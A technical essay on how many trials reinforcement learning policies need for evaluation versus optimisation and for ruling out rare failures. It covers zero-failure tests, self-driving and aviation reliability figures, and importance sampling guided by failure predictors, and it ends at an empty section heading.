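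For small problems, the theory does not settle the comparison. With 100 states and 4 actions, the same lower bound is about 39,000 samples and the upper bound is about 6.4 trillion. The two match "up to constant factors", but those constants differ by a factor of about a hundred million. The theorems show how the number of samples needed grows with the number of states, but they can't be used to estimate how many a particular project will need.

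A proof in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains this growth. It assumes the learner already knows how every action moves the system, so only the rewards at one step are unknown. The learner still has to find a state-action pair with a nearly maximal reward, and each query gives information about only one pair. This is the problem of finding the best of C slot machines, which takes on the order of ln(1/δ) · C/ε² plays. Here C is the number of pairs that the policies under consideration can reach at that step in the worst case. An evaluator avoids this search because it needs only an average over the states that one policy visits.

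A planner might need only a good action in the present state instead of a policy for all states. Szepesvári notes that the number of simulator queries then no longer depends on the number of states, but grows exponentially with the horizon, at least as fast as A^H for an effective horizon of H steps. He concludes that, without further structure, the number of queries any algorithm needs grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the horizon.

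### One right sequence in a million

In one simple task, only one sequence of 20 two-way decisions succeeds. Success earns 1, anything else earns 0, and nothing before the end shows whether the sequence is still on track. A designer faces the same problem as with the combination lock and its pass-or-fail evaluator, and a blind search that draws sequences at random needs about a million episodes on average. Evaluating a policy takes far fewer. A fixed sequence needs only one run, because the task involves no chance, and a policy that makes random choices needs at most 738 runs to estimate its average score to within 0.05.

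These evaluations need few test runs, but they do not guide the search. A policy that decides by tossing a coin has a value of about 0.000001, so 738 test runs will almost certainly average 0, as they will for almost every other policy.

The problem becomes easy if the simulator has a recognisable state for "the first k decisions were right" and can start from it. The learner can then work backwards, trying both actions at the last decision to see which one gives the reward, then both at the decision before to see which one leads to the good state, and so on. This takes 40 queries, two for each of 20 states. In the blind version, every history of decisions is effectively its own state, so there are about 2.1 million state-action pairs. Real braking resembles the easier version, because speed and distance show how an approach is going long before it ends.

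### When the model is known

When the transition probabilities are known, evaluating a policy still takes less computing time than optimising one, but how much less depends on how the problem is represented. If the probabilities are stored in an explicit table for S states and A actions, evaluating a deterministic policy requires only the rows for the actions it takes, which hold S² numbers. Szepesvári cites a result by Chen and Wang (2017) that finding a near-optimal policy can take on the order of S²A steps. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 10,000 numbers compared with roughly 40,000 steps, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

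Compact descriptions, such as a list of rules for how each variable changes, widen the difference. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) classifies how hard it is to decide whether a sufficiently good plan exists, depending on the description and on the plans allowed.

| Description | Plans allowed | Deciding whether a good plan exists |
|---|---|---|
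| Explicit table | Any | P-complete |
| Explicit table | Fixed list of actions | NP-complete |
| Compact | Short, without loops | NP^PP-complete |
| Compact | Short, with loops | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact | Any | EXP-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and EXP those it can solve in exponential time. NP contains problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. PP is the class of majority questions, where Liberatore placed the evaluation of compact policies. NP^PP combines NP and PP by allowing a computer to guess a plan and then answer a majority question about it. For braking, the guess would be 20 decisions to brake or not, and the majority question would cover every combination of grip, slope and brake temperature.

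*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* also states that if evaluating a plan is complete for some class C, deciding whether a good plan exists is typically complete for NP^C, which adds guessing a plan to evaluating it. When chance plays no part, as in the task with one right sequence, evaluating a fixed list of actions takes polynomial time, and deciding whether any short list succeeds is NP-complete.

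Restricting plans to fixed lists of actions can make the search harder. For a problem given as an explicit table, it is easy to decide whether any good policy exists but NP-complete to decide whether a good fixed list does. A fixed list cannot react to the state, so it cannot use the Markov property, which lets policy iteration improve each state's action separately. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) note in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* that good conditional plans often outperform any fixed list.

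These classes support a weaker conclusion than the sample counts do. Nobody has proved that NP^PP is larger than PP, or even that PSPACE is larger than P. Evaluating a compact plan exactly is already very hard, since PP contains all of NP. Random testing avoids that difficulty for each plan, but we still have to search for a good one.

### Choosing without knowing the value

Although the comparison has favoured evaluation so far, a designer can sometimes find the best action long before knowing its value accurately. Suppose that braking in some state has a true value of 0.9 and not braking 0.6. If both estimates are off by less than 0.15, they must rank the actions correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 98 episodes for each action are enough to achieve this with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the better action's value to within 0.01 with the same confidence takes 18,445 episodes, so evaluation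 is the harder problem in this case.

The gaps between action values vary from state to state. When an obstacle is far away, braking now or a moment later makes almost no difference, so an inaccurate estimate may well rank the two actions wrongly, but the mistake loses little value. A lemma in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses this to bound regret, the amount by which a policy's value falls short of the optimum. If action values are accurate to within ε, a wrong greedy choice loses at most 2ε, as before, and can occur only in states where the smallest gap between the best action and a worse one is at most 2ε.

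The average loss then depends on how many states have such small gaps. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this with a margin condition, under which the share of states with a gap below t is at most proportional to t^α. The regret then shrinks like the estimation error raised to the power 1 + α. If α = 1, the constant of proportionality is 1 and the error is 0.01, wrong choices occur in at most 2 per cent of states and lose at most 0.02 each, so the average loss is at most 0.0004 per decision. A hundred times as much data typically cuts the estimation error to a tenth and, with α = 1, the regret to a hundredth. The condition holds in every problem with α = 0, but then the regret shrinks no faster than the error. The paper is about learning from recorded data, but the step from estimation error to regret applies to any estimate of the action values,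 including one from a simulator.

*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) finds conditions under which regret falls faster than 1/√n, the usual rate for estimating a value from n samples, and proves a matching lower bound. One factor is how sharply the action value falls on either side of the best action. If the value is nearly flat there in a substantial share of states, the chosen action can be unstable even when the value estimates are accurate everywhere.

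Comparing whole policies can also take less data than estimating their values. Suppose that two braking controllers behave differently only on wet leaves, which are present in 1 approach in 100. If an engineer tests the controllers on separate approaches, it can take 500,000 approaches per controller to reduce the standard error of the difference in average performance to 0.001. If the simulator can replay the same approaches for both, the difference is zero in 99 per cent of them, and 10,000 paired approaches are enough.

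Testing only on wet leaves would take even fewer trials, but it may not be enough to identify the better controller. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this problem. Two policies take the same first action and then differ only in two rare states, which they reach with a combined probability of at most 3ε. One policy is right in the first rare state and the other in the second. An experimenter can visit both states deliberately and learn the rewards there quickly, but which policy is better also depends on which state comes up more often, and this can't be learned from the rewards. Similarly, one controller might brake better on leaves and the other on gravel, so the engineer would also have to know how common each surface is.

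Narang and colleagues prove that any reliable algorithm needs at least ln(1/(2.4δ))/ε episodes in this example, or about 212 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Estimating the value of each policy separately takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, or 10,000. Their algorithm achieves much of this saving by learning how one reference policy behaves and then estimating only how the others deviate from it. When each episode has a single decision, so no action affects later situations, estimating the differences alone is enough.

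### Testing against a threshold

An engineer who only wants to know whether a policy's value exceeds a threshold can run a simple test. Say the braking controller should pass if its value is at least 0.9 and fail if it is at most 0.8. If the engineer runs 600 episodes and passes the controller when its average return exceeds 0.85, the probability of each kind of error is below 5 per cent. This test often uses more episodes than necessary, because the number is based on the worst possible spread of returns and the test ignores what the engineer learns about the environment.

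In *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the test that needs the fewest samples. The tester draws transitions from a simulator, in fixed proportions across states and actions, and uses them to estimate a model of the environment. The tester can stop once the data rule out every model that would reverse the verdict. Ariu and colleagues prove that, for very small error probabilities δ, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as a constant times ln(1/δ). The constant is large when some model that would reverse the verdict is hard to distinguish from the true model.

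Finding the closest such model is difficult. In one example with three states and a threshold of 0, two models give the policy values of about 0.87 and 0.13, but the model halfway between them gives it a value of about −0.15. The models that put the policy's value above the threshold therefore do not form a convex set, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its members, and standard optimisation methods need a convex set.

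Their solution is to search the models within a certain distance of the estimate for the one that is worst for the current verdict, rather than search for the nearest model that reverses it. If the verdict holds even under that worst model, testing can stop. The search resembles a game in which an opponent chooses where each action leads, within the limits set by the data. The opponent's rule for choosing next states is itself a policy, so the tester can improve it with policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step in the direction that changes its value fastest. Efficient evaluation thus becomes a policy optimisation problem, although it optimises the opponent's policy and does not produce a better controller.

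In experiments with 2, 3 and 5 states and as many actions, the method needed fewer samples at every confidence level than an adapted algorithm for finding the best policy. These problems are tiny, and Ariu and colleagues used a simpler solver for them than the one for which they prove guarantees. The solver with guarantees repeats its search for every point of a grid with one dimension per state-action pair, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of pairs grows. The method saves samples but requires more computation, so it is most useful where each sample is hard to obtain.

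### Best, better, or known to exist

A designer may not need the best policy either. Bastani and colleagues also give counts for their three problems: finding the best policy, finding an improvement, and deciding whether an improvement exists. A solution to either of the first two can be converted into a solution to the next, so each is at least as hard as the one after it.

Their setting has one decision per case, such as choosing between two braking styles for each of 100 road surfaces. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the styles differ by at least 0.01 on every surface, about 6,640 observations per surface and style are enough to find the best choice everywhere with 95 per cent confidence. If the difference on one surface may be as small as 0.001, about 664,000 are needed. If it may be zero, no finite number is enough, because an algorithm that must abstain when unsure can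 never choose a style for that surface. The designer can improve on using one style everywhere by finding just one surface where the first style is clearly better and one where the second is.

Deciding whether an improvement exists can take even less data, because weak evidence from many cases adds up. Suppose an operator compares a new braking style with the old one once on each of a million stretches of road, and each comparison is noisy. On 10,000 stretches the new style gains one unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. On the rest it loses one unit, but the noise has a standard deviation of 10,000, so the new style still comes out ahead almost exactly half the time. In total, it should come out ahead in about 501,900 comparisons. If it gained nowhere, the expected number would be at most 500,000, with a standard deviation of at most 500, so the operator can be confident that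 the new style helps somewhere. But if the operator adopted it on the stretches where its measured gain was largest relative to the noise, it would do harm on most of them.

Bastani and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that deciding whether an improvement exists takes one observation per type and treatment, while finding an improvement takes a number that grows with the number of types. The growth is slow, with an exponent below 1/16, so a million types multiply the number by less than 2.4. The proof covers only monotone algorithms. If a monotone algorithm adopts a treatment for one type, it must adopt it for every type with stronger individual evidence. This restriction matters because the learner knows how noisy each type is. In the road example, a non-monotone algorithm could average the comparisons from the 10,000 less noisy stretches. Their mean gain of 1 has a standard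 error of 0.02, so the operator could adopt the new style on all of them.

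## How many trials it takes to rule out rare failures

Estimating the braking controller's average return to within 0.05 takes 738 episodes. Checking that it stays within its limit of 1 collision in 100,000 approaches takes hundreds of times as many episodes.

Estimating the collision probability to within 0.00001 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18 billion episodes, according to Hoeffding's formula. But the formula allows for outcomes spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1, while a controller that hardly ever collides produces nearly the same outcome every time. A test that uses this fact needs far fewer episodes.

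### A test that tolerates no failures

Suppose that the controller collides with probability p on each approach, independently of the others. The chance of n approaches without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer wants a controller at the limit, or worse, to have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through, so n must satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For p = 1/100,000, the exact count is 299,572 approaches. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes about 4.6/p approaches, or 461,000 here. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) puts the minimum for reasonable confidence at 1/p episodes, but that many episodes without a failure give only 63 per cent confidence.

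The 95 per cent describes how reliable the test is. The chance that a passing controller meets the limit may be higher or lower, because it also depends on how many of the tested controllers are bad.

Good controllers often fail this test. Version A from the earlier example, whose collision rate is exactly one in 100,000 approaches, fails 95 per cent of the time. A controller ten times safer still has a 26 per cent chance of failing. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a controller must collide no more than about once in 5.8 million approaches. The engineer can instead allow one collision in 474,000 approaches, or two in 630,000, but has to choose the rule before the test starts. Extending the test after each collision would give bad controllers extra chances to pass.

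Testing many candidates has the same effect. If 1,000 controllers are all just at the limit, the engineer has to test each one for ln(1,000/0.05)/p, or about 990,000, approaches to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing any of them.

### Measuring the rate itself

A clean test gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of the rate. As in the aircraft study, the relative standard error of an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, and n approaches produce np collisions on average. For a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 10 per cent,

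1.96/√(np) = 0.1, so np = 384.

The engineer therefore needs to observe about 384 collisions. At one collision per 100,000 approaches, that takes 38.4 million approaches, which is 128 times the zero-failure count. Running them on a test track at one approach a minute would take 73 years.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, show that the number of random trials needed to estimate a failure probability p must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. If it grows more slowly as failures become rarer, the expected number of failures in the test shrinks towards zero. The test then almost certainly records no failures and gives an estimate of zero, an error of 100 per cent.

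### Hundreds of millions of miles

Uesato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company that believes the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not deploy a car that has more than one such accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car meets this limit, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

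In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made similar calculations with American accident statistics for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support three claims with 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
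| The rate is at most the human rate (test without failures) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the distances in the last row, a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer than human drivers has an 80 per cent chance of proving it. After 5 billion miles, its chance would be 50 per cent. If the fleet were only 5 per cent safer, the distance needed to prove it from deaths would rise to 215 billion miles.

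A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. The longer test would also have to record about 96 deaths to give an estimate of the intended precision. The death rate for human drivers, which serves as the benchmark, would change during the test. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had fallen by 2013. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but putting that many on public roads for a test would already amount to deploying them.

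### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before there were learned controllers to test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a given critical system has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

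Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take if software is allowed to fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. If 10,000 copies ran in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. The zero-failure test would take three times as long.

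Running tests faster than real time helps if a system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that software with one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight control software receives ten or more inputs per second.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject about 20 years later. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main source of doubt was now the test equipment and the program that decides whether each output is correct. If an engineer sees a 1 per cent chance that the controller is unsafe in conditions the simulator cannot reproduce, no number of clean simulated runs will lower that figure.

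They also clarified that their earlier paper set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability testers can demonstrate, though it is often read as setting one at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

### What prior evidence can add

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to count what they already know. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper first considers an observer with no prior knowledge, who sees software run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is then

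t₀/(t₀ + t).

The observer should therefore give even odds that the software will run without failure for as long as it already has. To give even odds on a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Prior evidence can replace some of this testing. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) represents a tester's belief about a failure rate by a gamma distribution with two parameters, one that increases with every failure and one that increases with every test. In the simplest case, a tester with prior evidence equivalent to 200,000 clean approaches needs only 100,000 more to be 95 per cent confident that the braking controller meets its limit. But that tester is 86 per cent confident before the first test, and has to justify that confidence.

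One possible justification is a development method with a good record. If a method has met its reliability target in all n previous projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure on the next project is still 1 in 12. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes the projects are alike and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Counting a past project as a success also requires someone to have established that it met its target, which is the original problem.

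A record with an earlier version of the same controller looks more relevant, but it may not apply after retraining.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good engineering practice is better evidence that software has no faults than that its failure rate is below some number. Such evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a controller can never cause a collision, and assumes that otherwise its collision rate is just above the limit. About 75,000 approaches without a collision would then raise the engineer's confidence to 95 per cent. A 90 per cent prior might be reasonable for a short program with a mathematical proof, but it is hard to justify for a neural network with imperfect sensors.

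### When one failure outweighs everything else

So far, a collision has given the braking controller a return of 0, only 0.9 less than a typical good stop. On that scale, version A, with one collision in 100,000 approaches, has almost the same value as version B, with one in 1,000. But the operator's limit only makes sense if a collision is much worse than a missed reward. If one collision cancels the benefit of 100,000 good approaches, its return should be about −90,000. Version A's value then falls to about 0, and version B's to about −89.

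Random testing can easily miss this difference. In 738 approaches, version B has a 48 per cent chance of no collisions, and its average return would then be about 0.9 instead of −89. Even for version A, the rare losses add so much variance that estimating its value to within 0.05 takes about 124 million approaches. Hoeffding's formula, which uses only the range of the returns, gives a figure in the trillions.

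Uesato and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees for average returns work well when rewards are tightly bounded but are very weak when losses are extreme. A tester can avoid the extra variance from extreme losses by scoring a collision as 0, but then the average no longer measures what the operator cares about.

The size of the loss also determines how much testing the operator needs. If a successful approach gains g and a collision loses L, the controller does more harm than good once its collision rate exceeds about g/L. Ruling out such a rate takes about 3L/g approaches without a collision, so if the loss is ten times as large, the test must be ten times as long.

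### Holding training and testing to the same standard

In one of Uesato and colleagues' simulations, a humanoid robot learned to stand in fewer than 300,000 episodes, but random testing needed more than 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fall at least once. This is an uneven comparison of how hard training and evaluation are, because training had to meet a looser standard. It aimed for a high average reward, while testing had to detect a failure that happened about once in 110,000 episodes.

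An optimiser that aimed at the strict standard would also have few failures to learn from. Suppose a designer changes the braking controller and wants to know whether its collision rate has fallen from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. If collisions are the only evidence, the designer needs about 1.9 million approaches with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent error rate. Testing both versions therefore takes more than ten times as many approaches as the zero-failure test. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar problem with training by random sampling. Their humanoid's reliability did not improve steadily during training, which they attribute to how rarely the optimiser encountered failures.

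Software debugging shows the same pattern. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose programmers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the system's estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time, and total testing time was 22 times that. After 130 failures, the mean had risen to 1,054 units, and total testing time was 70 times the new mean. A failure-free run about three times as long as the mean would have been enough to confirm that level of reliability with 95 per cent confidence. The later improvements took longer because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first.

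Butler and Finelli extrapolated this process to the aviation requirement for six experimental programs. Finding the last fault that programmers would have to remove would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. The exact figures are unreliable, since the projection for one program extends a line through six data points across about 11 orders of magnitude. Still, they suggest that reaching such a standard by trial and repair is about as hopeless as verifying it by random testing.

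The general claim therefore fails when both tasks must meet the same standard and learn only from failures. But a designer can sometimes meet the strict standard without knowing that they have. Every approach provides information about stopping distance, and someone who understands braking can make the controller brake earlier. This might reduce its collision rate to 1 in a million before anyone has seen a collision. Random testing that counts only collisions would still need 300,000 approaches without a collision to show that the controller meets its limit.

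An evaluator could also use stopping distances, but only by assuming that they predict collisions. Littlewood and Strigini warn against this kind of assumption for software, which tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under excessive stress. A controller that always stops with two metres to spare in ordinary tests may still ignore an obstacle of an unusual shape. The designer can benefit from the assumption if it happens to be true, but the evaluator needs evidence for it. If training also had to guarantee that the controller meets its limit, it would have to include that evaluation and so could not take fewer trials than evaluation alone.

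Training usually stops once the controller meets the loose standard, so a strict test can easily take more trials than the training did. If a controller fails and the designer retrains it, the new version needs another 300,000 clean approaches, because the change may have introduced a new fault. At one approach a minute, that is 208 days on the test track for each version. This count applies when test conditions occur as often as they do in service. An evaluator who can concentrate on dangerous conditions may need far fewer approaches.

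## Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Most episodes in random testing occur in conditions that the policy handles easily. Suppose an engineer knows that all of the braking controller's collisions happen on wet leaves, which cover the road in 1 of every 100 approaches. If the controller collides once in 100,000 approaches overall, it must collide once in 1,000 approaches on leaves. To rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer needs 2,995 approaches on leaves without a collision, instead of about 300,000 random ones. On the test track, that takes 50 hours instead of 208 days.

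The saving depends on two assumptions that trials on leaves cannot check. If leaves cover the road in 3 approaches in 100, the same collision-free test rules out only collision rates above 3 in 100,000. If the controller also fails to detect unlit trailers, which it meets once in 10,000 approaches, it can pass every trial on leaves while colliding ten times as often as the limit allows. In 300,000 random approaches, it would hit about 30 trailers.

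To direct the tests, an engineer therefore has to learn in which conditions the controller fails, and then correct the results for testing those conditions more often than they occur.

### Learning where a policy fails

Uesato and colleagues ran the founding experiment on learned agents, using two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid starts in varying poses and has to stand without falling. In the other, a car has to drive round tracks of varying shape without hitting a wall. The tester can choose the starting condition x (the pose or the track) but cannot control the other chance events in the episode.

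Their method relies on a failure predictor, a function f(x) that estimates the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x. The finished humanoid fell so rarely that running it repeatedly to collect enough failures to train the predictor would have taken more than the roughly 300,000 episodes of the humanoid's own training.

Uesato and colleagues instead used failures from training, when the agent was weaker. For each training episode, they recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore, and whether it failed. They left out the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and 150,000 for driving. They then trained a neural network to predict failure from these records, which required no extra episodes to collect. To apply the network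 to the finished agent, the tester enters the final stage of training and the finished agent's noise level.

This can work, for example, when the failure probability is a product g(x)·h(θ), where g describes how hard the starting condition is and h how weak the agent is. An early agent that fails 1,000 times as often as the final one supplies 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn g. The final agent may fail too rarely to give a good estimate of h, but the search only ranks starting conditions, and h is the same for all of them. The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Early versions of a braking controller may show that leaves and wet cobbles are hard, but they cannot reveal a fault that arises late in training.

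### Finding a failure

Uesato and colleagues drew 10,000 starting poses at random, computed f for each, ran the humanoid from the pose with the highest value, and repeated this with a new draw until the humanoid fell. For driving, they drew 1,000 tracks each time. Fresh draws give some protection when the predictor is wrong about which condition is worst. If the predictor were exact, the quickest method would be to test the single worst condition repeatedly.

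They trained five agents for each task. The expected number of episodes before a failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for the median humanoid agent, and from about 1,000 to 5 for the median driving agent. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. When they searched for bad conditions among only 1,000 poses at a time instead of 10,000, the humanoid median rose from 33 episodes to 173.

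They also tried replaying the starting poses from which the humanoid had fallen during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes. One agent had learned to handle all of those poses, though it still fell from others.

A failure found this way shows engineers what to repair. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a similar predictor to choose training scenarios for walking robots and robot arms. They train a second policy on the risky scenarios and keep the original for ordinary situations. Failure rates fell by 59 to 67 per cent in simulated walking and arm control, and by 8 to 25 per cent on benchmarks for robots that follow instructions using camera images.

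One of their side experiments shows why a repair needs many different failures. They trained the same small network on two sets of examples for a classification task with ten exceptional regions. The first set covered ordinary cases broadly but repeated a single exceptional region, while the second covered all ten exceptional regions but had little variety among ordinary cases. On the nine exceptional regions missing from the first set, accuracy was 45 per cent after training on the first set and 77 per cent after training on the second. On ordinary cases, accuracy was 92 per cent with the first set but only 71 per cent with the second. An engineer who retrains a braking controller on its known collisions therefore also has to retest it in easy conditions.

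Predictors can also be useful while a robot is operating. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes one that gives a warning only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of actions is uncertain. This method predicted 91 per cent of failures. A warning may give someone time to intervene, but it is not an estimate of how often the robot will fail.

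### From failures to a failure rate

The humanoid failed once in 33 episodes, but each episode began from the worst of 10,000 poses, so 1 in 33 is not its failure rate. To estimate that rate, the tester can use importance sampling, which draws conditions from a chosen distribution, called the proposal, and weights each failure to correct for the difference between the proposal and the original distribution.

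Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in service and q(x) its probability under the proposal. If C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from n trials is the average of w(x)·C, with weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If the engineer stages half of the approaches on leaves instead of 1 in 100, each collision on leaves counts as one fiftieth of a collision. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every condition in which the policy can fail.

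The choice of proposal determines how much the estimate varies. Write P for the true failure probability. Every weighted outcome has mean P, so its variance is its mean square minus P², and only the mean square depends on q. Because C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, and the mean square is

Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x))² · f(x) = Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit for this sum:

(Σ p(x)√f(x))² = (Σ [p(x)√f(x)/√q(x)] · √q(x))² ≤ Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) · Σ q(x).

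The last sum is 1, since q is a probability distribution. The two sides are equal only when the two factors inside the middle sum are proportional to each other, which means that

q(x) ∝ p(x)√f(x).

The best proposal distribution therefore multiplies each condition's natural probability by the square root of its failure probability. If the controller is 100 times as likely to collide on leaves as on dry asphalt, the engineer should oversample leaves by a factor of 10 relative to dry asphalt.

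Oversampling by the full factor of 100 would produce more collisions but a worse estimate. If q is proportional to p(x)f(x) and every condition carries some risk, the mean square is exactly P, the same as for random testing. Trials on dry asphalt become so rare that a collision there gets a very large weight, which cancels all the benefit of the extra collisions on leaves. Arief and colleagues warn more generally that hitting failures more often does not by itself produce a better estimate than random testing.

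The best proposal needs fewer trials when failures are more concentrated. If the braking controller collides once in 100,000 approaches and every collision happens on leaves, the best proposal needs a hundredth of the trials. If half of the collisions happen on leaves and the other half are spread evenly over all other approaches, it needs 60 per cent of the trials, and only 9 per cent of those should be on leaves.

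Uesato and colleagues applied the square-root rule by drawing starting conditions from the natural distribution and accepting each with probability √f(x). They ran the agent only from accepted conditions, which saves time because computing f is much faster than running an episode. They then weighted each failure by 1/√f(x) and multiplied the total by the average of √f over natural conditions. If the predictor is too high by the same factor everywhere, the error cancels out of the estimate.

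| Task and goal | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure (median) | 1,000 episodes | 5 |
| Driving: estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: find one failure (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate by random testing needed more episodes than training did, while the guided estimate needed about a twentieth as many as training. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,000, but the number needed to estimate the rate by a factor of only 34, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to include every kind. The estimates are also imprecise, with a margin of a factor of 3 either way at 95 per cent confidence. For a braking controller whose collision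 rate is exactly at its limit, the estimate could be anywhere between 1 collision in 300,000 approaches and 1 in 33,000.

That precision can be enough to choose between candidates. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could only pick among them at random. With the guided estimates, the tester could discard the weak versions quickly and choose one that was more than three times as reliable.

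### Methods that follow a danger score

Other methods learn the proposal from the tested policy. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to learned driving policies on a simulated stretch of motorway with five other cars. The method needs a continuous score for danger, and they used the shortest time to collision during the run. In each round, the method draws traffic situations from the current proposal, keeps the most dangerous, for example the worst 1 per cent, and shifts the proposal towards them, so near misses lead the search towards collisions. Under the final proposal, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20 per cent faster.

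Sampling from a learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing, but learning the proposal also takes runs. For a policy that steered by laser measurements, O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each to learn it. A further 100,000 runs then gave an estimate of 20 dangerous events per million, with a standard error of 9, compared with 14 for 100,000 random runs. If they had used all 600,000 runs for random testing, the standard error would have been about 6. Learning the proposal was worthwhile for a camera-based policy, where it took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. After 50,000 further runs, the standard error was 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 4.6 for random testing.

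Multilevel splitting uses the same kind of score but copies promising runs instead of changing the proposal. Suppose 1 approach in 10 brings the car within three seconds of a collision. The tester continues from those approaches with new random events and finds that 1 in 10 of the continuations comes within two seconds. Multiplying the fractions from five such stages gives 1 in 100,000, and at 1,000 runs per stage this takes 5,000 runs. The copies must vary enough to reach every kind of failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines such stages with an adaptive mixture of proposals. In numerical examples with failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the combined method's advantage over two related methods grew as failures became rarer.

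Both approaches need a score that rises before a failure. Uesato and colleagues used neither because their only signal was whether the agent had failed. The choice of score also affects which failures the search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end crashes, and the search found many sideswipes.

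### Adversaries that act during the episode

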